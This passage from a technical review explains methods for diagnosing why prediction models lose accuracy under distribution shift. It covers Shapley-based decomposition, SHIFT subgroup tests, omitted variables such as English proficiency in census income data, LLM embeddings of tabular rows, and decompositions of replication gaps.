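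Feng and colleagues define a partial outcome shift as one in which the target outcome depends on W, the variables in s and the source risk, which is the probability of the outcome that a patient with the same covariates would have had in the source. They include the source risk because discarding the variables outside s would change the predictions even if nothing differed between the two populations. If s is empty, the shift is an ordinary recalibration, in which risk changes by the same amount for everyone with the same W and source risk. A hospital that schedules extra follow-up visits for heart-failure patients with kidney failure would produce a partial shift involving kidney failure.

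To score a partial shift, let Δ(x) be the actual change in conditional risk between source and target, and Δₛ(x) the change that the partial shift would produce. The value of s for the outcome term is

v(s) = 1 − E₁[(Δₛ(X) − Δ(X))²] / E₁[Δ(X)²]

The score is 1 if the partial shift reproduces the change for every kind of case, and 0 if it does no better than assuming no change. It resembles the R² of a regression, except that it measures variation around zero rather than the mean. The score for conditional covariates has the same form but uses changes in average loss for each value of W.

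A new example shows why Feng and colleagues don't score a partial shift by its effect on average loss. A lender records each borrower's employment and housing. Half of the borrowers are self-employed and half are salaried, and within each group, half own their homes and half rent. In the source, 20% of borrowers in every group default. In the target, the default rate rises to 40% for self-employed borrowers, whether they own or rent, and stays at 20% for salaried borrowers. The model predicts that every borrower will repay.

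| Partial shift | Predicted rise in error, salaried | Predicted rise in error, self-employed | Average rise | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalibration only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Housing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Employment | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

Every row gives the correct average, but only the employment row gives the correct change for each group. Shapley values then divide the scores equally between recalibration and employment, with nothing for housing.

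The method doesn't need a causal graph, but without one it can't always identify which variable's shift caused a drop in performance. In the original version of the two-hospital example, the only direct change was in the age mix, and the error rate depended only on the blood test. If the analyst puts both age and the test in Z and leaves W empty, a partial shift in either one reproduces the change in loss exactly. The Shapley values then assign half the change to each, although the test's distribution changed only because the age mix did. If the analyst makes age a baseline variable instead, the method correctly assigns the whole drop to the baseline term.

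The results depend on how the analyst divides the variables into baseline variables W and remaining variables Z. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing baseline variables that come earlier in the causal order. If W describes patients on arrival and Z describes their treatment, the conditional-covariate term measures a change in treatment policy, and the outcome term measures a change in how well treatment works. Without causal knowledge, the analyst can choose as W the variables for which the loss ought to stay the same, such as race or sex. Moving more variables into W makes it easier to tell the remaining ones apart but may widen the confidence intervals. The method also cannot rank the baseline variables, because the score needs some variables to define the groups it compares.

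### Debiased estimates

The terms and scores depend on conditional risks and density ratios, which the analyst has to learn from data. Plugging the learned functions directly into the formulas gives biased estimates, because the errors of flexible machine-learning models shrink more slowly than sampling noise as the sample grows. Confidence intervals around these estimates are off-centre, and more data may not fix this.

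Feng and colleagues correct for this by estimating the bias on held-out cases and subtracting it. For the three main terms, the correction is the same as in the estimator by Quintas-Martinez and colleagues, which adds the weighted errors of a regression to its average prediction. The scores for partial outcome shifts depend on cases with exactly the same source risk, and the correction is not mathematically valid there, so Feng and colleagues round the source risk into 20 bins. In their simulations, with 2,000 to 16,000 cases, the coverage of intervals meant to contain the truth 90% of the time approached 90% as the sample grew. Intervals from uncorrected estimates did not reach 90% coverage.

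The preprint also uses a simulation to test whether the ranking helps to repair a model. The model is refitted on target data using the source risk, the baseline variables and the highest-ranked variables from each of five methods. With one ranked variable, accuracy was 80% for the preprint's ranking and 75% to 78% for the others, but with three, all five methods reached 80% or 81%.

### Heart failure and public insurance

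Feng and colleagues applied the decomposition to the two models from the first section. The readmission model lost accuracy on heart-failure patients mainly because of covariate shift. For this model, they used 3,750 patients in each population, all from one San Francisco hospital, with four demographic variables as the baseline variables and 16 diagnosis codes as the conditional covariates.

A standard comparison of means found significant differences in nearly every variable, which would have left the hospital with almost all of them to investigate. The decomposition attributed most of the importance for the conditional-covariate term to two diagnoses: drug-induced or toxic-related conditions, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. The confidence intervals were too wide to show which diagnosis mattered more. Clinicians at the hospital found the importance of these diagnoses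 plausible because substance use is a major cause of heart failure there, and over 80% of the heart-failure patients report current or past use. Feng and colleagues suggest combining care programmes for substance use with reweighting on the two diagnoses, though they did not test either.

The insurance analysis used 3,000 records from Nebraska and 6,000 from Louisiana, with sex, age and race as baseline variables and 31 others as conditional covariates. Annual income was clearly the most important variable for the outcome term, perhaps because the cost of living differs between the states. The order of the remaining variables was uncertain. Revising the model with the highest-ranked variables worked as well as or better than revising it with variables chosen by a random forest.

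A variable's high importance for the outcome term doesn't show whether behaviour, measurement or an unrecorded factor differs between the states. The ranking only compares the variables in the data.

### SHIFT: testing for any subgroup that got much worse

Estimating a score for every variable takes a lot of data. Singh and colleagues, who include several members of the same team, replace the estimates with yes-or-no tests in a method named SHIFT. The analyst begins by choosing the smallest subgroup worth worrying about, as a share ε of each population, and the largest rise in loss that is tolerable, τ. SHIFT then tests two hypotheses about every subgroup A of at least that size:

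- Outcome-conditional shift raises the loss in A by at most τ: E₁[R₁(X) − R₀(X) | X in A] ≤ τ.
- Covariate shift raises the loss in A by at most τ: E₁[R₀(X) | X in A] − E₀[R₀(X) | X in A] ≤ τ.

Rejecting a hypothesis means that the model's performance worsened by more than the analyst was prepared to accept for at least one subgroup. In the lender's opening example, the outcome term was zero, but the error rate for salaried borrowers rose by 0.15. With τ = 0.05, the test should reject the outcome hypothesis, given enough data. The test does not count the model's improvement for self-employed borrowers.

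There are too many possible subgroups to check them all, so SHIFT uses part of the data to pick a suspect one. It fits models of the two conditional risks and selects the cases whose estimated rise in risk exceeds τ. It then uses the rest of the data to test whether the subgroup's rise exceeds τ. The test needs separate data because a search for the worst-looking cases will find some even if nothing has changed. For covariate shift, the suspect subgroup combines hard cases that have become more common with easy cases that have become rarer, to maximize the rise in average loss within the subgroup.

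In the simulation where outcomes changed for 7.8% of cases, SHIFT detected the change in 56% of repeated runs. Two standard kernel tests, which look for any difference between distributions, detected it in 26% and 6%. In a similar simulation with covariate shift, SHIFT detected the shift in 94% of runs and the kernel tests in 0% and 46%. SHIFT was less reliable at identifying the affected cases. Singh and colleagues report that it recovered the true subgroup with an accuracy of 73.7% for the outcome shift and 41.9% for the covariate shift. A positive test is therefore stronger evidence that a shift affected some subgroup than that SHIFT identified the right one.

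### Why a candidate stays when its test does not reject

If either hypothesis is rejected, SHIFT searches for variables that could explain the rise in loss. The candidates are partial shifts similar to those of Feng and colleagues, but without the division into W and Z. For each candidate, SHIFT tests the hypothesis that no subgroup of at least the minimum size has a rise in loss more than τ above what the candidate predicts. If the hypothesis is rejected, the candidate leaves a substantial rise unexplained, so SHIFT discards it. Otherwise, SHIFT keeps the candidate for a human to investigate.

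For the lender who records employment and housing, a partial shift in housing predicts a rise of 0.10 for everyone. The actual rise for self-employed borrowers is 0.20, so 0.10 remains unexplained. With τ = 0.05 and enough data, the test rejects housing and keeps employment, but with τ = 0.10 it would keep both.

This reverses the more familiar approach, which assumes a variable doesn't matter and flags it if a test rejects that assumption. The reversal guarantees that if the true shift is among the candidates, SHIFT keeps it at least 95% of the time in large samples. But it can also keep any number of wrong candidates, and with too little data it may reject nothing and flag every variable. A candidate that includes all the covariates passes by construction because it reproduces the whole shift, so the method is informative only when the candidates involve a few variables or groups of variables.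 If it rejects all of these, the analyst has to try larger sets or another form of shift.

Singh and colleagues plot the p-value of each candidate explanation to show how strongly it is flagged. A high p-value means that the data are compatible with the explanation, but it is not the probability that the explanation is right.

### Bias from conditioning on a subgroup

SHIFT's covariate test can flag a variable unrelated to the loss. Suppose that in both regions half of the lender's borrowers are self-employed, and the error rate is 30% for them and 10% for salaried borrowers. In each group, 20% apply online in the old region and 80% in the new one, but how people apply has no effect on repayment. The overall error rate is 20% in both regions.

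The subgroup of salaried borrowers who apply offline and self-employed borrowers who apply online is four fifths salaried in the old region and four fifths self-employed in the new one. Its error rate rises from 14% to 26%, although the only thing that changed was how people apply. Statisticians call this collider bias. Employment and the way of applying both determine who belongs to the subgroup, so looking only at its members creates a link between the two.

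Singh and colleagues remove covariates that are uncorrelated with the loss before they run the covariate tests. This left 18 of 34 features in their insurance study and 20 of 27 in their readmission study. The filter works for the lender, but it would probably keep a harmless variable that is correlated with a harmful one. For example, if self-employed people were more likely to apply online, the application method would be correlated with the loss and would stay in the test. The outcome test doesn't have this problem, because it compares the two conditional risks on the same target cases.

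### Targeted fixes

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a neural network that predicts public insurance, using 3,166 records from Nebraska and 12,000 from Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points, and SHIFT identified subgroups harmed by each kind of shift. The subgroup for outcome-conditional shift contained about half of the Louisiana records and lost 19.4 points. Those affected included unemployed people and people whose parents are not in the labour force. When they grouped the features into five categories, they found that demographic variables could explain the losses from both kinds of shift.

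A comparison of three repairs used 2,000 further records from Louisiana. The first retrained the model for everyone on all features. The second also applied to everyone but used only employment-related features, which an existing method, TE-VIM, had identified. The third, targeted repair changed predictions only for the subgroup that SHIFT had found, by fitting a new model on the old model's predictions and the demographic variables. The table gives the AUC (also called AUROC) in per cent, with 95% intervals.

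| | Everyone | Subgroup where the original model did badly | Subgroup harmed by full retraining | Subgroup harmed by the employment-based repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 69.2 (67.0–71.4) | 59.0 (55.3–62.3) | | |
| Full retraining | 73.0 (71.0–75.0) | 67.3 (64.0–70.4) | 41.8 (24.6–59.2) | |
| Employment-based repair | 73.0 (71.0–75.1) | 64.9 (61.6–67.9) | | 63.7 (56.6–70.5) |
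| Targeted repair | 74.8 (72.8–76.8) | 67.7 (64.4–70.4) | 66.4 (46.8–83.6) | 65.0 (57.5–71.5) |

The targeted repair has the highest AUC in every column, but its advantage over full retraining is small both overall and in the subgroup it was meant to help, and the intervals overlap. The large difference, 66.4 against 41.8, comes from a subgroup so small that the interval for the targeted repair spans 37 points. Singh and colleagues also found that subgroup by searching for people whom full retraining had harmed, so the comparison favours any other repair. The result supports the more modest claim that changing the model for some people can work as well as changing it for everyone, with less risk to people for whom it already worked.

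The second study gives better evidence that SHIFT can find a cause. Singh and colleagues took a readmission model trained on heart-failure patients at an academic hospital and applied it at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. The two datasets had 7,468 and 6,515 patients, respectively. Average accuracy fell by 6.1 points, and by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up about 42% of the safety-net patients. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both kinds of shift.

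Singh and colleagues suspected that a variable that explains both kinds of shift might be defined differently in each population, so they checked how the hospitals' data had been extracted. They found that visits had been extracted differently, and after they corrected this, the covariate test was no longer significant. Collecting new labels would have been an expensive way to work around the error. The number of visits was also by far the most important input to the model, so an error in it could greatly harm its predictions.

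Singh and colleagues also applied the first stage of SHIFT to a model that detects toxic comments on news articles, comparing comments that mention women with the rest. Accuracy was only 1.3 points lower for comments that mention women, but SHIFT found evidence that covariate shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points in some subgroup with at least 5% of the comments. It found no evidence of outcome-conditional shift. In the affected subgroup, comments mentioning women were more often about politics, society, race and identity. Singh and colleagues found this by using a language model and reading comments, because the tests for individual variables need interpretable variables.

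### What a flagged variable means

All three methods need labelled cases from the target and can compare outcomes only where the two populations overlap. They differ in what else the analyst must supply and in what their results mean.

| | Region algorithm | Hierarchical decomposition | SHIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices and assumptions | A disagreement threshold, and accurate predictors for both populations | A sensible division into W and Z, and partial shifts close to the real one | A minimum subgroup size, a tolerance, and candidates that include the real shift |
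| Real data, source and target | 20,000 and 4,000 | 3,750 and 3,750; 3,000 and 6,000 | 3,166 and 12,000; 7,468 and 6,515 |
| Allowance for chance | None | Confidence intervals | Hypothesis tests |
| Meaning of a flagged variable | It helps to describe where outcomes differ | It accounts for a share of the variation in how much the loss changed | The data have not ruled it out as an explanation |

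Singh and colleagues say that the hierarchical decomposition needs unrealistically large datasets, but their own insurance study used more records than the study by Feng and colleagues. The advantage of SHIFT is clearer in simulations, where it could detect a shift with as few as 500 cases. For reasonable power, Singh and colleagues recommend subgroups of at least 100 cases, which means at least 2,000 cases in total if the smallest subgroup of interest is 5% of the data.

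The two teams studied the same insurance task in the same pair of states, but Feng and colleagues ranked income first while Singh and colleagues flagged demographics. These results don't strictly contradict each other. Feng and colleagues made age, sex and race baseline variables, which their method cannot rank, so demographics had little chance to come first. Singh and colleagues tested whole categories of features, and income was one of several in the employment category. They also looked for an explanation that holds in every large subgroup, rather than the variable that accounts for most of the variation.

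The repairs also don't establish which variables are behind the drop. The repair that used employment-related features reached an AUC of 73.0 and the one that used demographics reached 74.8, with overlapping intervals. The demographic repair also changed predictions only for a subgroup, while the other changed them for everybody, so even a clear difference in AUC could have come from who received the new predictions rather than which variables produced them.

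## Income prediction from California to Puerto Rico: an outcome shift traced to a missing variable

SHIFT and similar methods can only flag variables that are in the data. An outcome-conditional shift may come from a variable missing from the data, such as the age of the businesses run by the lender's self-employed borrowers. In the income data, Liu and colleagues identified a likely missing variable, and adding it removed most of the California model's performance drop in Puerto Rico.

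### How a missing variable changes P(Y | X)

Let U be an omitted variable. Among cases with a given x, the outcome rate is an average over the values of U:

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σ P(Y = 1 | x, u) P(u | x)

The first factor describes the mechanism, which is how the outcome depends on both x and u. The second is the share of cases with that x that have each value of U. An analyst who records only X and Y can estimate the sum but neither factor. If the mechanism is the same in source and target, the outcome rate still changes by

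P₁(Y = 1 | x) − P₀(Y = 1 | x) = Σ P(Y = 1 | x, u) [P₁(u | x) − P₀(u | x)]

Suppose U is 0 or 1, and in both populations the outcome occurs in 80% of cases with U = 1 and 20% of cases with U = 0. Among cases with this x, U = 1 in 70% of the source and 20% of the target. The outcome rate is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 in the source and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 in the target. The rate almost halves, although the probability of the outcome given x and u is the same in both populations.

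The rate changes only if U affects the outcome among cases with the same x and the share of those cases with U differs between the populations. A difference in the overall share is not enough. For example, if one state has more graduates only because it has more teachers, and the data include occupation, the share of graduates among teachers can be the same in both states. In that case, leaving out education would cause no outcome-conditional shift.

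The table compares three models on these cases.

| Model | Source error rate | Target error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X only, fitted to the source | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| X only, refitted to the target | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| X and U, fitted to the source | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first model predicts Y = 1 for everybody, the second predicts Y = 0 for everybody, and the third predicts that Y equals U. The third model is the best in both populations and needs no labels from the target. U = 1 is still less common in the target, but this is now a covariate shift, and it is harmless because the model's error rate is the same for both values of U. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest looking for new covariates X′ that keep the distribution of Y given X and X′ similar in both populations, as education did for their West Virginia model.

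### English proficiency

The region algorithm had picked out college-educated people in business, legal and educational jobs. Liu and colleagues reasoned that these jobs need communication skills, and that people in Puerto Rico mostly speak Spanish while Californians mostly speak English. The American Community Survey records how well people speak English, but the standard income dataset omits this variable. They added it and retrained XGBoost on Californians alone.

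| Accuracy (%) | California | Puerto Rico | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original nine covariates | 81.7 | 71.4 | 10.3 |
| With English proficiency | 81.8 | 79.7 | 2.1 |

These figures are from the July 2023 preprint, which Wang and colleagues have since revised. The conference version has the same drops in its captions but slightly different accuracies, which imply drops of 9.6 and 1.8 points. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

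Liu and colleagues ran 22 training methods with 200 configurations each, with and without the new variable, and report a significant gain in Puerto Rico for all of them, so the improvement was not specific to XGBoost.

Adding English proficiency brought no significant improvement when the target was South Dakota. The California model loses 9.9 points of accuracy there, and DISDE attributes 65% of the loss to outcome-conditional shift. Based on the formula above, the variable probably didn't help because few South Dakotans speak English poorly, so language can hardly explain why they earn less than similar Californians. In the survey data, 73.0% of South Dakotans earn less than $50,000, compared with 58.9% of Californians. Lower local wages and prices are a more likely reason. Puerto Rico presumably also has lower wages for reasons unrelated to language, so language is unlikely to be the whole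 explanation there.

Liu and colleagues claim only that the missing variable "may be one cause" of the shift. In his 2024 talk, Namkoong goes further and attributes the outcome-conditional shift to the model's lack of a language variable. The evidence better supports Liu and colleagues' more cautious claim.

### When a new variable only relabels the loss

The outcome term shrank substantially when Liu and colleagues added English proficiency. On its own, this would be weak evidence that language explains the shift, because adding a variable can shrink the outcome term even if the variable explains none of the shift.

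Suppose all of the lender's borrowers have the same recorded covariates. In the old region, they all use national banks and 20% default. In the new region, 20% use national banks and default at the same 20% rate. The other 80% use a regional bank that has no branches in the old region, and half of them default. The model predicts repayment for everyone, so its error rate rises from 20% to 44%.

Without a column for the borrower's bank, DISDE puts the whole rise of 0.24 in the outcome term. With that column, the two regions overlap only on customers of national banks, whose default rate has not changed. The outcome term falls to zero, and DISDE counts the whole 0.24 as covariate shift, in the shared-to-target term. Adding the column doesn't help the lender, because the old region has no customers of the regional bank. A model trained there can't learn about them and still gets 44% of the new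 borrowers wrong. It is also impossible to tell whether these customers default because of who they are or because of something that happened in the new region.

In the extreme case, a column contains the name of the region. The source and target samples then don't overlap and the outcome term is undefined, but software may still report a value for it. Suppose the domain classifier gives every source case a probability of 0.01 of coming from the target, and every target case 0.99. All cases within each sample then get equal weights, so the weighted averages equal the unweighted ones and the whole drop appears in the outcome term. A column that nearly identifies the region can make the drop appear in either term.

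English proficiency may have some of this effect. If most Californians speak English well and most Puerto Ricans don't, the shared distribution contains mainly Puerto Ricans with good English and Californians without it, so the outcome term describes neither population well. An analyst can check for this by training the domain classifier with and without the new variable. If the classifier separates the two places much better with the variable, part of the fall in the outcome term is probably relabelling.

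The fall in the total drop is better evidence. The total drop is the difference between two measured accuracies, so it doesn't depend on overlap, a shared distribution or a domain classifier. In the lender's example, it stays at 0.24 whether or not the data include the borrower's bank. Accuracy rose by 0.1 points in California and by 8.3 points in Puerto Rico, so the drop didn't shrink because the model got worse on the source. The Californian records must therefore contain a relation between English and income that also helps to predict income in Puerto Rico.

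This relation may differ between the two places. About 89.4% of the Puerto Ricans in the data earn less than $50,000, so always predicting a low income would be almost ten points more accurate than the improved model. If income given all the covariates, now including English, had the same distribution in both places, the best rule for California would also be best for Puerto Rico, and no constant prediction could beat it. So either an outcome-conditional shift remains, or California has too few people resembling Puerto Ricans for the model to learn the right rule for them. The improved model's relative regret is still at least 0.203/0.106 − 1, or 92%, compared with at least 0.286/0.106 − 1, or 170%, for the original model.

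The remaining drop of 2.1 points also understates the problem, because income is easier to predict in Puerto Rico than in California. A model that transferred perfectly would be at least 7.6 points more accurate in Puerto Rico.

The variable could also help for a reason other than the one Liu and colleagues had in mind. Californians who speak little English are often immigrants, and they may earn less because, for example, employers don't recognise their foreign qualifications. A model trained in California would learn that limited English goes with low income. In Puerto Rico, many people speak limited English and most incomes are low, so the model would predict low incomes for many of them and usually be right, even if English made no difference to pay there. Comparing how income varies with English among otherwise similar people within each place would help distinguish the two explanations.

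### Four explanations for the same change

An omitted variable is only one possible cause of an outcome-conditional shift. Cai and colleagues also list changes in measurement error and in people's behaviour, and the way cases get into a dataset can cause a shift too. In the example with U, the outcome rate for a given x fell from 0.62 to 0.32. Each row of the table gives a different explanation for this fall.

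| Explanation | What differs in the target | Resulting outcome rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omitted variable | U = 1 in 20% of cases instead of 70% | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 |
| Changed mechanism | The outcome rates for U = 1 and U = 0 are 0.38 and 0.18 instead of 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.7 × 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.32 |
| Changed measurement | The records miss 30 of every 62 positive outcomes | 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32 |
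| Selection | A positive case is 0.29 times as likely as a negative one to enter the data | 0.62 × 0.29 / (0.62 × 0.29 + 0.38) ≈ 0.32 |

In every row, an analyst who has only X and Y sees 32 positive outcomes per hundred cases with this x. More records would only make the estimate of 0.32 more precise. DISDE, the Shapley methods and SHIFT use only the recorded variables, so they cannot tell the rows apart either.

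The explanations call for different repairs. If the mechanism has changed, the analyst needs labels from the target. If measurement has changed, refitting the model to target labels makes it worse. The old model predicts Y = 1 for everybody and is wrong about 38% of the true outcomes. The refitted model would predict Y = 0 and be wrong about 62% of them, but its error rate measured against the target labels would be 0.32, compared with 0.68 for the old model. If selection explains the shift, the repair depends on whether the model will be used on everybody or only on the kind of cases that enter the data.

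Measuring a covariate differently can have the same effect as recording the outcome differently. This happened with the two hospitals in the previous section, whose data on emergency visits had been extracted differently.

Selection also affects the census data. To build the income task, researchers keep only people over 16 who usually work at least one hour a week and have an income of at least $100. Selecting people by a recorded covariate such as age leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. But the income rule selects on the outcome, since everyone it removes earns less than $50,000. It therefore raises the share of high earners among people with the same covariates, and does so more where very small incomes are common. The effect of a $100 limit is probably tiny, but a higher limit could create a noticeable shift in P(Y | X) between two states where similar people earn the same.

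To choose between the explanations, an analyst needs information from outside the original columns, such as an audit of the labels or a description of how cases enter the data. The most direct test of the omitted-variable explanation is to record U in both populations. If the outcome rate given x and u is the same in both, the change in U can account for the shift, though U may be a proxy for another variable that changed with it.

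Data from several targets can also help test whether U is the only thing that changed. If the mechanism is fixed, the outcome rate is a linear function of the share of cases with U = 1, so a third population with a share of 45% should have a rate of 0.47. A rate far from that would mean that something else changed too. South Dakota provides a crude version of this test. English proficiency does not explain the California model's poor performance there, so language is not the general reason the model does badly elsewhere.

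A model that uses only the causes of an outcome can still be affected by this kind of shift, because some of those causes may be missing from the data. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) concludes that the assumptions behind causal predictors are unlikely to hold in the tabular data it covers.

### Language-model embeddings of census rows

Liu and colleagues could add English proficiency because the survey had recorded it. Often nobody has recorded the missing variable. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tried to use a language model's general knowledge to make up for the missing information. Their method has four steps:

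1. Write each census record as text, with a description of the task and one short sentence giving the value of each covariate.
2. Pass the text to e5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model that converts it into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the outcome from the embeddings of 20,000 labelled people in one source state.
4. Optionally, continue the training on 32 labelled people from the target state, which is called fine-tuning.

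The study tested this on the three census tasks in WhyShift: income, public health insurance and moving house. Each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico served as the source for all the others, which gives 51 × 50 = 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in total. The study compared 22 algorithms in 261,000 configurations. It measured performance by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes, so that the rarer outcome counted as much as the common one. DISDE again attributed most of the larger performance drops to outcome-conditional shift.

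The table shows the percentage of pairs where the embedding method beat every method trained on the ordinary columns. It includes only pairs where the best method led the second best by more than one point.

| Task | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on 32 target cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 85 | 86 |
| Moved house | 78 | 86 |
| Public health insurance | 45 | 56 |

Zeng and colleagues also examined the 500 pairs in each task with the largest outcome-conditional shift. Without fine-tuning, replacing the ordinary columns with embeddings raised the neural network's score by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 points for moving house, but lowered it for insurance. Fine-tuning then raised the insurance score by 5.4 points, to 2.2 points above XGBoost. Across all 2,550 insurance pairs, fine-tuning raised the score by an average of only 1.2 points.

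These gains probably don't come from recovering missing variables. The embedding is computed from the record, so two people with the same record have the same embedding, even if one has U = 1 and the other U = 0. In the example above, the source and target error rates of a model with only X add up to 0.38 + 0.68 = 1.06 if it predicts Y = 1 for everybody, and 0.62 + 0.32 = 0.94 if it predicts Y = 0. No model using only X, or any embedding of X, can do better than 0.94, while a model with U reaches 0.40.

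This matters for Zeng and colleagues' theoretical argument. Their upper bound on the target error includes the lowest combined error that any one model can achieve on the source and the target, and they conjecture that embeddings reduce this quantity. Embeddings can do so when the models are simple, because they may make the relation between X and Y easier to represent. But embeddings cannot reduce the part of the error that comes from U, even with a larger language model than the one they used in 2024.

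The gains without fine-tuning more likely arise because embeddings reflect the meaning of the covariates. A network that receives occupations as arbitrary codes has to learn about each one separately, whereas similar occupations have similar embeddings. Fine-tuning helps because the target labels contain information about the new outcome rates. In the example, about 10 of 32 target cases would be positive, which is usually enough to show that Y = 0 is now the better prediction. The results fit this explanation, since fine-tuning helped most where the outcome-conditional shift was largest.

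Zeng and colleagues also tried to supply the missing context directly. They took descriptions of each state's economy from Wikipedia, or background information about the task from GPT-4, and appended an embedding of this text to the embedding of each person in that state. Without fine-tuning, the added text improved the income predictions but worsened those for moving house. With fine-tuning, the Wikipedia text raised the insurance score by 1.4 points on average, but both kinds of text again lowered the score for moving house.

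One would expect mixed results from this design. Everyone in the source state has the same description, so the network can't learn how outcomes depend on it. Replacing the source's description with the target's therefore has a close to arbitrary effect on the predictions. The state description is in effect a domain label, like the column with the name of the lender's region. Training on many states at once would at least include different economies, although 50 states are few examples from which to learn how an economy affects incomes.

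The methods also used more labelled data than the figure of 32 suggests. Zeng and colleagues used another 32 target labels to choose each method's settings, including for the methods they describe as having no adaptation. They call this selection "near-oracle". The fine-tuned networks therefore had 64 target labels and XGBoost had 32. When the embedding network used all 64 labels for choosing settings, it did worse on moving house and insurance than with 32 for settings and 32 for fine-tuning, and only slightly worse on income. So fine-tuning probably helps beyond the value of the extra labels.

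The labels used to choose settings also had equal numbers of each outcome. Only 10.6% of people in the Puerto Rico data earn more than $50,000, so an analyst labelling people at random would need to label about 150 to find 16 high earners.

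## Repeated experiments across sites: whether covariate shift predicts the rest of the shift

An analyst who has covariates but no outcomes from the target can measure covariate shift but not outcome-conditional shift. Liu and colleagues could trace the California model's failure to a missing language variable only because they had incomes from Puerto Rico. When outcomes are missing, it would help to know whether the size of the covariate shift predicts the size of the outcome-conditional shift.

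Repeated experiments are a good place to check whether covariate shift predicts the rest of the shift. Several teams run the same experiment on different people, using the same treatment, questionnaire and analysis, so the remaining differences come from the participants and from small unplanned deviations, such as a noisier room or a more persuasive assistant. Researchers also know the outcomes at every site, so they can hide one site's outcomes, predict them from another site, and measure the error.

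### Splitting the gap between an original study and its replication

Many published effects shrink or vanish when someone repeats the study. In one large project in psychology, only 39 of 100 replications succeeded by the organisers' criteria. A common explanation is that the new participants differ from the old ones. In *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023) measured how much of the gap between the original and repeated results this explains.

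Write θ₀ and θ₁ for the effect of the treatment in the original and the replication populations, and put hats on the values that the two studies estimated. Let θ_X be the effect in a population with the original's covariates in which everything else is as in the replication. Some studies also record mediators, variables through which the treatment acts, such as mood when the treatment is a funny film. Let θ_XM be the effect when the mediators also respond to the treatment as they did in the original. The gap is then

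θ̂₀ − θ̂₁ = [(θ̂₀ − θ̂₁) − (θ₀ − θ₁)] + (θ_X − θ₁) + (θ_XM − θ_X) + (θ₀ − θ_XM)

The four parts are sampling variability (which includes publication bias), covariate shift, mediation shift and a residual. For the lender, this means changing the default rates first and the mix of borrowers second, because the mix changes while everything else already matches the new population.

Jin and colleagues simulate an example with both kinds of shift. A treatment encourages students to read before class, and reading helps younger students more. The replication recruits older students, which is covariate shift, and delivers the treatment less well, which is outcome-conditional shift.

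| Population | Mean age | Share who read because of the treatment | Points gained by reading | Effect on the test score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 19 | 0.50 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Original's ages, replication's reading habits | 19 | 0.25 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Replication | 21 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |

Covariate shift accounts for 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 of the gap of 2.5, and mediation shift accounts for the remaining 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5.

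In a second version, reading adds 6 points for students who have taken calculus and 1 point for the rest, and nobody recorded who had taken it. All of the original students had taken calculus, but only half of the replication students had, mostly the older ones. The effect is 3.0 in the original and about 0.9 in the replication. Reweighting the replication to an average age of 19 leaves a group in which only about 13% have taken calculus, so the effect falls to about 0.4, further from the original, and the covariate part is negative. The residual, at about 2.2, is larger than the whole gap.

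The method assumes that both studies randomize treatment in the same way and estimate the effect with the same regression. Every kind of person and every mediator value in the original must also occur in the replication. If the two studies took place in different countries, country can't be a covariate, so any unrecorded differences between the countries end up in the residual.

To estimate the parts, Jin and colleagues reweight the replication's participants, as evenly as possible, so that each treatment group has the same average characteristics as in the original. They then rerun the regression with those weights and see how much of the gap closes. Where they suspect publication bias, they correct for it by assuming that the original would have been equally likely to be published with any p-value below 0.05. The correction doesn't cover researchers trying several analyses and reporting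 the best one, which would also inflate the residual.

### What the recorded variables explained

Jin and colleagues applied the method to three pairs of studies in detail.

In the first, Dutch students watched a film of a car crash and then thought about it while following a moving dot, as patients do in one therapy for trauma. They answered 1.14 fewer questions correctly than a control group. In a Californian replication the difference was 0.09. The replicators suspected that depression explained the smaller effect, since over 13% of their students had moderate or severe scores and none of the Dutch students did. But reweighting on depression, age, sex and baseline ratings of the memory closed hardly any of the gap, and adjusting for the mediators didn't help either. The remaining gap was statistically significant. Another replication in the Netherlands also found little or no effect, which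 counts against cultural differences as the explanation.

In the second pair, American students who watched a comedy montage valued delayed payments about $3 higher than students who watched a nature film, whereas British students valued them 6 cents lower. The replicators thought the montage had failed to cheer people up, perhaps because the comedian had since died, but adjusting for mood didn't reduce the gap between the two results. The remaining gap was statistically significant before correcting for publication bias but not after, so chance and selective publication could explain all of it.

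The third pair of studies tested whether asking people to judge the accuracy of one headline makes them more discerning about which COVID-19 news they share. The estimated gain in discernment was 0.034 in the original study (856 participants) and 0.015 in the replication (1,583 participants). The two samples differed in reasoning scores, scientific knowledge and politics, but these differences explained essentially none of the gap between the two estimates. This is partly because discernment is the difference between the effects on true and false headlines, and adjusting for covariates moved both effects by about the same amount. When Jin and colleagues looked at true and false headlines separately, the adjustment cut each gap by roughly half, though neither reduction was statistically significant.

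The recorded variables explained almost nothing in the three headline results, and perhaps half in two supplementary ones. Three pairs are too few to give a general percentage, and Jin and colleagues don't offer one. Their result agrees with the Many Labs projects, in which dozens of laboratories repeated the same psychological experiments and found that differences between samples explained few of the failures to replicate.

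### Intervals that miss too often

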